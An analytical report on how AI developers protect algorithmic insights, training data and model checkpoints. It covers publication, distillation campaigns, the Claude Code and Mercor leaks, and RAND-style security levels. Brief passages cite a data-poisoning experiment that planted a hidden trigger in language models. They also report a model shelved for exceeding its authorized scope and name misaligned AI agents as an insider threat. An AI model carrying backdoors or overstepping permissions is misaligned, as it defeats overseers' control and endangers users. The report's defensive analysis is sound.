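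### Papers and open-weight releases

A company that publishes a technique in a paper gives it to every rival at once, usually with enough detail to reproduce it. Google did this with the transformer in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did it with RLHF the same year.

Some companies also release a model's weights for anyone to download. People who download these open weights can read the architecture directly, while customers who use a model through an API can only guess at it. The weights don't include the training data or the full training recipe, but developers often publish a technical report alongside them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can later remove the model, which deters casual users. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the release itself as irreversible, and publishing a method is irreversible too.

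Leading American developers publish less than they used to. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed and their training procedures secret from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, data and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. In May 2023, the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, had told staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on papers it considered strategic.

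If better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, six months of progress makes it about 1.7 times as effective. A rival that learned only from Google's papers, and got all of them six months late, would need about 1.7 times as much compute as Google to keep up. That is a real handicap, but a well-funded company could overcome it by buying more compute.

Other developers continue to release their work. Alibaba and DeepSeek have become important suppliers of open-weight models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. A company's secret can therefore become public when another company finds the same technique and publishes it.

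Internal secrecy rules can stop a researcher from publishing without permission. They don't settle when the company should give permission, and they have no effect on authors who work elsewhere.

### What a product reveals

Customers can sometimes recognize an insight as soon as they try the product. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The company announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had longer to think, though it did not publish the training method. Rivals then knew that this line of research worked and could spend less effort trying others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention that outsiders can find clues to a model's design in benchmark results and marketing material.

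OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that the model writes before its answer, and showed customers a summary instead. Google at first let people read Gemini's traces, then hid them too. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that Google feared rivals would train on the traces. He adds that some prominent early research on reasoning had relied on them, so outside researchers also lost a resource when Google hid them.

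Restricting what employees tell each other can't hide what a product visibly does. To keep the idea of a reasoning model to itself for longer, OpenAI would have had to delay releasing o1.

### The leak of Claude Code

Some AI products include software that runs on the customer's computer, where anyone can inspect it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is one example. The Claude model stays on Anthropic's servers, while a program on the customer's machine, called a harness, controls which tools the model can use and what instructions it gets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harness design among algorithmic insights because it can make the same model more capable.

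At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a file that should have stayed inside the company. TechSpot (2026) identifies it as a source map, which programmers use to turn compressed code back into readable code when debugging. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain start-up found the map, decoded the program and posted it online. The code had more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code.

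Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. The code showed how the harness works, which a competitor could use to improve its own, and contained further evidence of an unreleased model. It did not include Claude's weights. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Days before the 2026 leak, it had also left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

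An automatic check for debugging files before each release probably would have prevented the leak. Dividing information between teams would not have, because the people who package a program need its code. A security researcher told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but if Anthropic is right, the normal safeguards were too weak to catch the file.

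### Distillation

Developers distill a model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers, discarding the bad ones and training another model to give similar answers. They often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the original form of distillation, the second model learns to match the probabilities the first one gives to each possible next word. API customers don't get enough information to do that, so rivals generally train on the text of the answers.

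A model's answers give a rival some of the benefits of the recipe that produced the model, without revealing the recipe. For example, a rival that gets thousands of good solutions to programming tasks has less to work out for itself. A rival can also use the stronger model as a grader. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, and such scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

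In that February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a much higher figure for Alibaba, taken from Anthropic's September report.

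| Disclosed by Anthropic | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies that avoid censored topics |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
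| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28 million | Claude's capabilities in general |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million, from May to July | Claude's capabilities, to improve its Qwen models |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. All five figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this.

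The February campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, so the WSL3 limit on requests per login might not have stopped them if it was high enough to accommodate busy customers. Anthropic says one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

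In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

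Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates. They say the company distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. But their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month later. Other models on the list, such as GPT-4o, existed early enough, and DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1. The list may therefore describe that later work, but it can't show how the company trained the original R1.

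Lambert doubts that distillation explains much of what Chinese developers have achieved. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax's exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage. But he adds that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and that large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, for which a rival still needs chips and good engineers.

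Lambert wrote in February, before Anthropic published the higher figures for Alibaba. If those 151 million exchanges were as long as he assumed, they would contain about 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so the volume is harder to dismiss. His point about reinforcement learning still holds.

Chinese officials reject the accusations, and critics of the American companies note that those companies have also trained models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* makes this criticism in its report on a letter OpenAI sent to a House committee on February 12, 2026. In the letter, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research. American developers also learn from Chinese models. The South China Morning Post reported that the US start-up Thinking Machines used other companies'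 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data.

Secrecy inside Anthropic could not have stopped any of this, because the answers came from a product it sells. A company can defend itself only by controlling who uses the product and what they see. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the companies now share information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The three agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, though a company that suspected the wrong account would give a paying customer worse service.

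Some evidence suggests that defenses can work. In October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This is the company's own measurement, and it covers Claude's reasoning but not its ordinary answers. Some rivals also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on its replies, which would look more like normal use than large numbers of similar questions would.

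### How long a secret lasts

The shelf life of an insight is how long it gives its owner an advantage. It ends when another team discovers the insight or a better technique replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

How long a secret lasts depends heavily on the number of capable rivals. Suppose each rival independently has a 5% chance of discovering a technique each month. The secret then has a 54% chance of lasting a year with one rival, but less than a 5% chance with five. The monthly figure is invented, and real teams are more likely to succeed or fail together because they read the same papers and work on the same problems. Even so, a company with perfect security can't count on keeping an insight for long if several good teams are looking for it.

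The spread of reasoning models is the clearest example with known dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched o1 on difficult mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek published both its weights and a description of how it trained the model. By then, Google had released its own reasoning model. Moonshot described a similar training method in the same week as DeepSeek.

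These developers may not have made the discovery independently, since they had all seen o1 and knew what to aim for. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to create R1, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning traces. If the accusation is true, the 130 days partly measure how long it took to copy o1.

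The 130 days also exclude the time before o1's release. In November 2023, journalists reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, later renamed Strawberry, that led to o1. If OpenAI already had the central idea then, it kept its advantage for about 14 months before R1 appeared. A new training technique may be most valuable before the release of a model that uses it, which is when internal secrecy can protect it.

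Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. It had earlier put the average at three months. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Epoch's 2024 estimate was much longer, at 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, an apparent lag of four months could be nearly eight.

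Even an accurate estimate of the lag between rival models would be only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts. A developer can match a rival's score with different techniques, more compute or distillation, without learning the rival's insight. This matters most for insights that reduce costs. If a company learns to train the same model with half the compute, its test scores may not change, so a competitor could match them for years without discovering the method.

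The lag can also outlast the secrets behind it. A developer may know exactly how a frontier model works but still need months to get enough chips, or it may finish a model and wait to release it. A rival closed company may also make the same discovery before any open-weight developer does and tell nobody.

If the average insight does take about four months to spread, a thief gains much less than the largest claims suggest. If insights triple effective compute each year, four months of them multiply it by 3^(4/12), or about 1.4. If the annual gain is sixfold, the factor is 1.8. A lag of eight months raises the two figures to 2.1 and 3.3. All of these are far below the 10 to 100 times in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, though a single unusually important insight could be worth much more than the average.

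### Whether to publish less

Biologists faced a similar question over H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both worked in high-containment laboratories, whose rules were meant to keep the virus from escaping and didn't determine whether a journal could print the results. That December, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would help others repeat the work. After reviewing revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both papers in full by the end of June. A weight-based security level for AI has the same limit as those laboratory rules, since a company can meet it fully and still publish whatever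 it likes.

Supporters of restriction worry first about malicious use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect developers to keep releasing increasingly capable open models unless governments intervene. They think these releases would greatly increase the danger from malicious groups, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons, and they doubt that investment in defenses could keep up. They also list better protection for algorithmic secrets among the problems that need research.

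The argument is strongest for cheap fine-tuning and prompting techniques, which a small group could apply to a public model. Defenders of openness reply that most such techniques also help doctors, teachers and programmers, who vastly outnumber terrorists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether society gains or loses when broadly useful insights spread, a question they consider highly contested. They think the answer might change as AI systems become more capable.

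Restricting publication also helps a company or country keep its lead, since a published technique gives rivals what they would otherwise have to find or steal. People who favor publication usually reply that it benefits both sides, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs, and researchers often prefer employers who let them publish. But a company that publishes while its rivals keep their best work secret gives them more than it gets back.

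One argument against restriction is that it would hinder safety research, much of which happens outside the leading companies. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models or tries to explain how they work. Outsiders don't have enough information to rule out other explanations for what they observe. If developers also stop describing their training methods, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a dangerous behavior comes from the data, the training or something else.

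RLHF shows how difficult it would be for companies to publish their safety research and keep only the rest secret, as supporters of restriction propose. Its inventors wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and several of them were known for their work on safety. Their method later became one of the main reasons chatbots were useful enough to sell. If they had kept it secret because of its commercial potential, researchers elsewhere would also have gone without a safety technique.

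Secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny, because journalists, regulators and academics can't criticize a training method they don't know about. A company could instead show its methods to reviewers who promise confidentiality, as Anthropic has said it will in some cases. This keeps the methods from rivals, but the company chooses the reviewers, and a small group is likely to miss problems that thousands of readers would find. Confidential review is therefore a sensible compromise for the most sensitive techniques, but a poor substitute for publishing the others.

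Critics also fear that secrecy would concentrate power in whichever company or government held the best techniques. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* finds signs that open models compete with closed ones on price and capability, and that competition would suffer if only a few companies knew how to build good models. Barnett and Scher think a secretive national AI project in the US would carry a low risk of misuse but a high risk of locking in bad values or authoritarian rule. For a world with little regulation, they rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of lock-in as medium. They reject both options and prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, which would remove much of the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing lock-in but looks politically unlikely.

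Opponents of restriction argue that other people will find most insights anyway. The four months between o1 and R1 support this argument, at least for ideas that are visible in a product and that several strong teams are pursuing. Supporters reply that a few months could matter a lot if AI progress becomes much faster, and that a small malicious group could probably never make these discoveries itself. The second point is right, but such a group can wait until a capable developer publishes the technique or releases a model that uses it, as DeepSeek did with R1. A single company can therefore delay the spread of an insight by publishing less, but stopping it would take agreement among all the developers able to rediscover it.

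## Training data and unreleased checkpoints

DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method in January 2025 but kept the training data private. About a week later, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing data and code, which other developers wanted even though they already had the weights and method.

Neither of RAND's two sets of security levels covers training data. RAND left it out of the 2024 weight levels because it is so often public or bought, and the 2026 insight levels, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, include only the know-how for preparing it.

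Unreleased checkpoints are weight files, so security levels for model weights cover them. In practice, checkpoints can still be left exposed if a company loses track of some copies or waits to secure a model until it has tested it.

### Which data is scarce

RAND's reasoning works well for scraped text. Anyone can download FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text that Hugging Face published in 2024. It has about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Someone who stole an ordinary web collection would gain little. An unusually well-filtered collection would be worth more, because a thief with the filtered text may not need the filtering method.

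Expert data is much scarcer. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard questions, good answers and corrections to a model's mistakes. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits these experts, had reached $500 million in annualized revenue by September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). That is about 90 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of V3's final training run. The comparison is loose because Mercor's revenue comes from several developers and part of it goes to the experts, but a rival that stole a large expert dataset could still save a lot of money.

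Developers also buy or build environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a code repository with a bug. The model attempts a task there and earns a reward if it succeeds. The grader that determines the reward can be a program that runs tests, a list of criteria or another model. Environments and graders are scarce because somebody has to build each one and check that the model can't earn the reward by cheating.

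A list of criteria may be only 500 words long, so a limit on outgoing data would protect it no better than it protects a written recipe. It is unclear whether RAND's insight levels cover such a list. A developer may buy it from a contractor like any other data, but it also describes in detail what the developer wants its models to do, which is close to design know-how.

An owner can keep using a model after its weights are stolen, but may have to replace test tasks that leak. Once the tasks and answers are on the public web, other models can learn them in training, and a high score is no longer strong evidence of ability.

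User data is scarce because only a company with many customers can collect it on a large scale. Conversations show what people ask for, which answers they reject and where they give up. Companies may also share some of this data with vendors. In a September 2026 lawsuit, two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

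Meta tried to collect similar data from its own staff by recording their computer activity. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, June 2026) reported that the program had caused an internal leak. Meta then paused it, according to *'Watching Really Smart People'* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Such a dataset can put other secrets at risk because a recording of a researcher's screen may include source code and unpublished results.

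Keeping data practices secret also makes tampering harder. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine spies who break into an AI company, learn what its data filters let through, and fill public code repositories with harmful material that will pass the filters and end up in the next model's training data. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. This suggests that an attacker who understood the filters would not have to get much material past them. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something subtler.

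### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. Mercor was among the companies affected and, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the first to say publicly that the campaign had breached it.

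Lapsus$, the group that stole Microsoft's source code in 2022, later claimed to have Mercor's data. The Next Web, citing the hackers' claims and court filings, listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The Record reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. The samples that Lapsus$ posted appeared to include messages from the workplace chat service Slack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

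AI companies worried most about their training methods. The Next Web, drawing on a Wired report, said the hackers may have obtained clients' data selection criteria, labeling instructions and training strategies. Nolan mentioned reports that clients' datasets and details of secret projects had leaked, but called the reports unconfirmed.

Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation on June 25, saying that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor had good reason to play down the damage, since it faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). It also did not rule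 out that some customer information leaked, or say what kind. Mercor has confirmed a breach and some loss of personal data, but the theft of training methods remains possible but unproven.

After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a Wall Street Journal passage republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor nevertheless said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

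*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor customers in July. In November, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value before the breach. The remaining customers may have seen private findings that reassured them, or they may have had nowhere else to get so many experts. But other vendors could reasonably conclude that a company can have a serious breach without losing much business.

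RAND's weight levels include measures for vendors. At WSL2, a company reviews its suppliers' security, and at WSL3 it expects their security to match its own. The WSL3 measure would help a lot if the company applied it to a data contractor. But a security team focused on weights could easily overlook a contractor that never handles them.

Mercor's explanation suggests that developers could protect this material more directly by keeping tasks, answers and graders on their own platforms and having contractors work there. Some information would still get out. TechInformed found that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools a project may use, so instructions could end up in all of them. Plaintiffs say the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, which could show the tasks they were working on. Contractors also have to read a grading guide to apply it, so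 a rival might learn what it says by getting someone hired.

### How checkpoints escape protection

For each of the five environments RAND considered, the table lists the kinds of weights a company is likely to have there and a weakness that could expose them.

| Environment | Typical weights | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The latest checkpoint and many earlier ones | Nobody has fully tested the model yet |
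| Research | Base models, experimental versions and versions that never refuse | Researchers make many copies |
| Internal deployment | Models that staff use before release, or instead of it | No launch date forces a security review |
| Public API | The finished model and customers' fine-tuned versions | The servers have to answer requests from the internet |
| Customer premises | A copy on another organization's machines | The developer depends on the customer's security |

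Developers save many checkpoints during training because large runs often stop unexpectedly and have to restart from the last one saved. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or nearly nine a day.

A checkpoint used to resume training includes the weights and the optimizer state, a set of running averages used to decide how much to adjust each weight. In one common setup, each weight takes two bytes and the extra information needed to resume training takes another 12, so the full checkpoint is seven times as large as the weights alone. A thief who just wants to run the model needs only the weights.

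Researchers routinely copy and change weights. They may fine-tune dozens of versions of one model, each nearly as capable as the original. From WSL2 on, a company is supposed to regulate and monitor copies across its network, and RAND warns that a single less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Researchers can make copies easier to regulate and monitor by saving a small add-on file for each experiment instead of a complete new model.

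Some research versions of a model are more dangerous than the product. Developers train versions that follow instructions and never refuse, because they need them to measure how much help a model could give with, say, a biological weapon. A thief could misuse one of these immediately, whereas a base model just continues whatever text it gets and would take some work to make it follow instructions.

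Security rules based on capabilities also have a timing problem, because a model can become dangerous partway through training, before the company runs its main tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this by requiring tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. But the last fourfold increase covers the final three-quarters of a run's compute, and all of that training could happen between two tests. Anthropic allowed for this by setting its warning thresholds below the level it considered dangerous. RAND mentioned the simpler option of applying security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

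Old checkpoints can also become more dangerous over time, because someone who steals an old base model can improve it with fine-tuning and reasoning techniques that didn't exist when the developer tested it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of future models that it uses heavily internally, for as long as the company exists. Archived weights are among the easiest to secure because they don't have to serve customers. A company could keep them on an isolated network, as RAND recommends for stored weights at WSL5, long before it could do the same for a model in daily use.

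RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly, and arguably two. One was Meta's Llama. The other came from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy got attention because it performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Stronger security on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the leak.

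An attacker may not need the weights to use a model that a company has held back. The security firm Halborn (2026) wrote that unauthorized users had used Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Halborn's short blog post is weak evidence, but if it is right, those users got the model's answers without its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

### Which duties apply to a shelved model

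OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

OpenAI therefore has at least two sets of weights to protect, neither of which has a release date. California's SB 53 fairly clearly applies to both because they are unreleased, but it sets no minimum level of security. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so its requirements for a model that no customer can use are less clear.

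OpenAI's framework may require more. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a "Critical" model also needs them during development. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed the earlier GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as capable, shelving it should not reduce its protection. If it were only High, the required protection would depend largely on whether OpenAI counts internal use as deployment.

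The base model is a harder case. It might do poorly on a test of hacking ability because it hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools, but a thief could train it to do both. A sensible rule would be to protect a base model as strongly as the most dangerous model someone could cheaply make from it. OpenAI would have to do this while its researchers are still working on the weights, whereas it could move the shelved version to isolated storage.

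The fault that stopped the release might not deter a thief, who could try to train it away or tolerate it. The fault could also create a risk inside OpenAI if staff kept using the model, since a system that exceeds its permissions might reach files it should not access. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the main threats to a developer's systems, along with states, insiders and terrorists.

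### What a thief can learn from weights

The architecture is the easiest design choice to recover from a stolen weight file. The file consists of large tables of numbers, and the number and dimensions of these tables show how many layers the model has, how wide each layer is and how many tokens the model recognizes. Anyone who opens the file for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, can count its 126 layers. A new kind of component would probably appear as a table with an unfamiliar shape, although the thief would still have to work out how the model uses it.

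A thief could also recover some of the training data from the weights, because models memorize part of it. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages. Someone with stolen weights could make as many attempts as their chips allowed, and nobody could block them. But the weights don't include a list of failed experiments or a direct record of the training settings or the order of the data, so much of the training recipe would remain unknown.

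A thief with two checkpoints could compare them to learn about the training that came between. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The method searched public text for documents that would push the first set of weights towards the second. A model trained only on those documents sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. A thief using this method would therefore have found a fairly good substitute for the original dataset without recovering it.

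Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on one narrow subject. They could identify the subject from the differences, even when both versions were processing unrelated text. These traces largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, and commercial developers' training data is usually that varied.

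Both experiments involved fine-tuning, which is far simpler than the months of training behind a frontier model. Someone with a long series of checkpoints could also test each one for sudden improvements, which might show when the developer changed its data or settings. Researchers could test how well this works on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, which published 154 checkpoints of each model and the training data in its exact order. The risk is plausible but will remain unmeasured until someone runs such tests on much larger models. A company can reduce it cheaply by storing base models and finished models in separate places with different keys, so that a thief who gets one has nothing to compare it with.

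## Security levels designed for algorithmic insights

Two published schemes set separate security levels for algorithmic secrets. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI developers, sets a limit on how much information may leak. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights lists the measures a company would need. Both use RAND's five classes of attacker, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 state operations.

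### The levels in AI 2027

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on security, splits RAND's security levels into two sets, one for model weights and one for secrets. A company is at level 3 for weights if it has a 95% chance of preventing an OC3 attacker from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. The secrets security levels, SSL1 to SSL5, cover the most useful 10 kilobytes of text from the past month, whether code or plain language. At SSL3, a company has a 95% chance of keeping an OC3 attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of that text.

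One kilobyte is about 160 words, so a single leaked paragraph could be enough to fail the test. Dean compares it with a two-terabyte weight file and says that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth. The two sizes differ by a factor of two billion, which strengthens the argument.

This definition is useful because it states what counts as a failure. It would be hard to apply, though, because somebody would have to rank a month's research by usefulness, and no company can measure how many useful words an employee revealed in a casual conversation. It also doesn't specify how often the attacker may try. If an attacker made one independent attempt each month, each with a 5% chance of success, the company would have only a 54% chance of avoiding a serious leak for a year.

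Dean estimated that in December 2024 start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at weight level 2, mainly because about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights. Google might have been at level 3. Algorithmic secrets were much less secure. Dean thought that a targeted phishing attack or a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights. An OC2 attacker has a budget of up to $10,000, so the companies would be below SSL2 if that bribe worked.

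Dean expected Chinese developers to stay at about SSL2 while they trailed the US, because they published their models and gained more from sharing ideas than from hiding them. In the scenario, they become secretive only after China steals an American company's weights in early 2027, which narrows the gap and makes China more worried about American sabotage. The scenario also has China starting to merge its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but in September 2026 US agencies accused six separate Chinese developers of distillation.

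The most useful part of the forecast is its estimate of how many people know the secrets. Dean expected the leading US company to have about 2,000 privileged employees through 2026, defined as those with authorized access to more than a tenth of the month's most useful information. Dean assumed that 0.5% of them were leaking to the other side, roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, and that the share would peak at 1%, or about 20 people, in 2026.

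In the scenario, the US government then helps the company cut the group to 200 people and later to about 100. Dean thought there would probably still be a spy among the 200, which fits the assumed rate. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one among 200 is 87%. Among 100 people it is still 63%, so the second cut would help only if the company had some idea whom to remove. Dean expected the company to reach SSL5 in 2028, mostly by using superhuman AI systems for surveillance and security decisions, which no company can count on having today.

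### RAND's five insight levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, by what a company does. Each level includes the weight security level with the same number and all lower levels, and adds measures to protect insights. The table shows the number of additions listed in RAND's overview of each level.

| Level | Compartments | Staff | Buildings | Devices, networks, data and software | Total |
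|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ISL2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| ISL3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 26 | 37 |
| ISL4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 39 |
| ISL5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The totals are approximate, since RAND's detailed appendix lists five additions at ISL1 and 16 at ISL2.

Most of ISL1 is the same as WSL1. At ISL1, a company keeps its experimental AI systems off the public internet, installs software that detects intrusions, and turns off macros, the small programs inside office documents that attackers often use.

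ISL2 closes gaps that an opportunistic attacker might find. The company encrypts laptops, manages phones centrally, trains researchers to expect spies and collects devices from people who leave. It reviews any plan to train a model on sensitive insights, since a model that customers can use might reveal them. Managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, but no technical control enforces this rule.

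At ISL3, the company divides its insights into formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the lists and records what moves between compartments. Researchers can't use their own devices or USB drives for this work, and their computers restrict copying and screen capture. The company also screens new employees and looks for unusual behavior. To protect the training recipe, the system assembles the recipe's sensitive parts only when a training job runs, and removes or locks the assembled version afterwards. This leaves fewer complete copies, though the people who wrote the parts still remember them.

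ISL4 assumes that a capable state is trying to get in. Systems that run the most sensitive work have no internet connection, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. Sensitive conversations take place in soundproof rooms, and the company shields some rooms against stray radio signals. Staff have to get approval for foreign travel, submit papers for review and report relationships that someone could use to pressure them.

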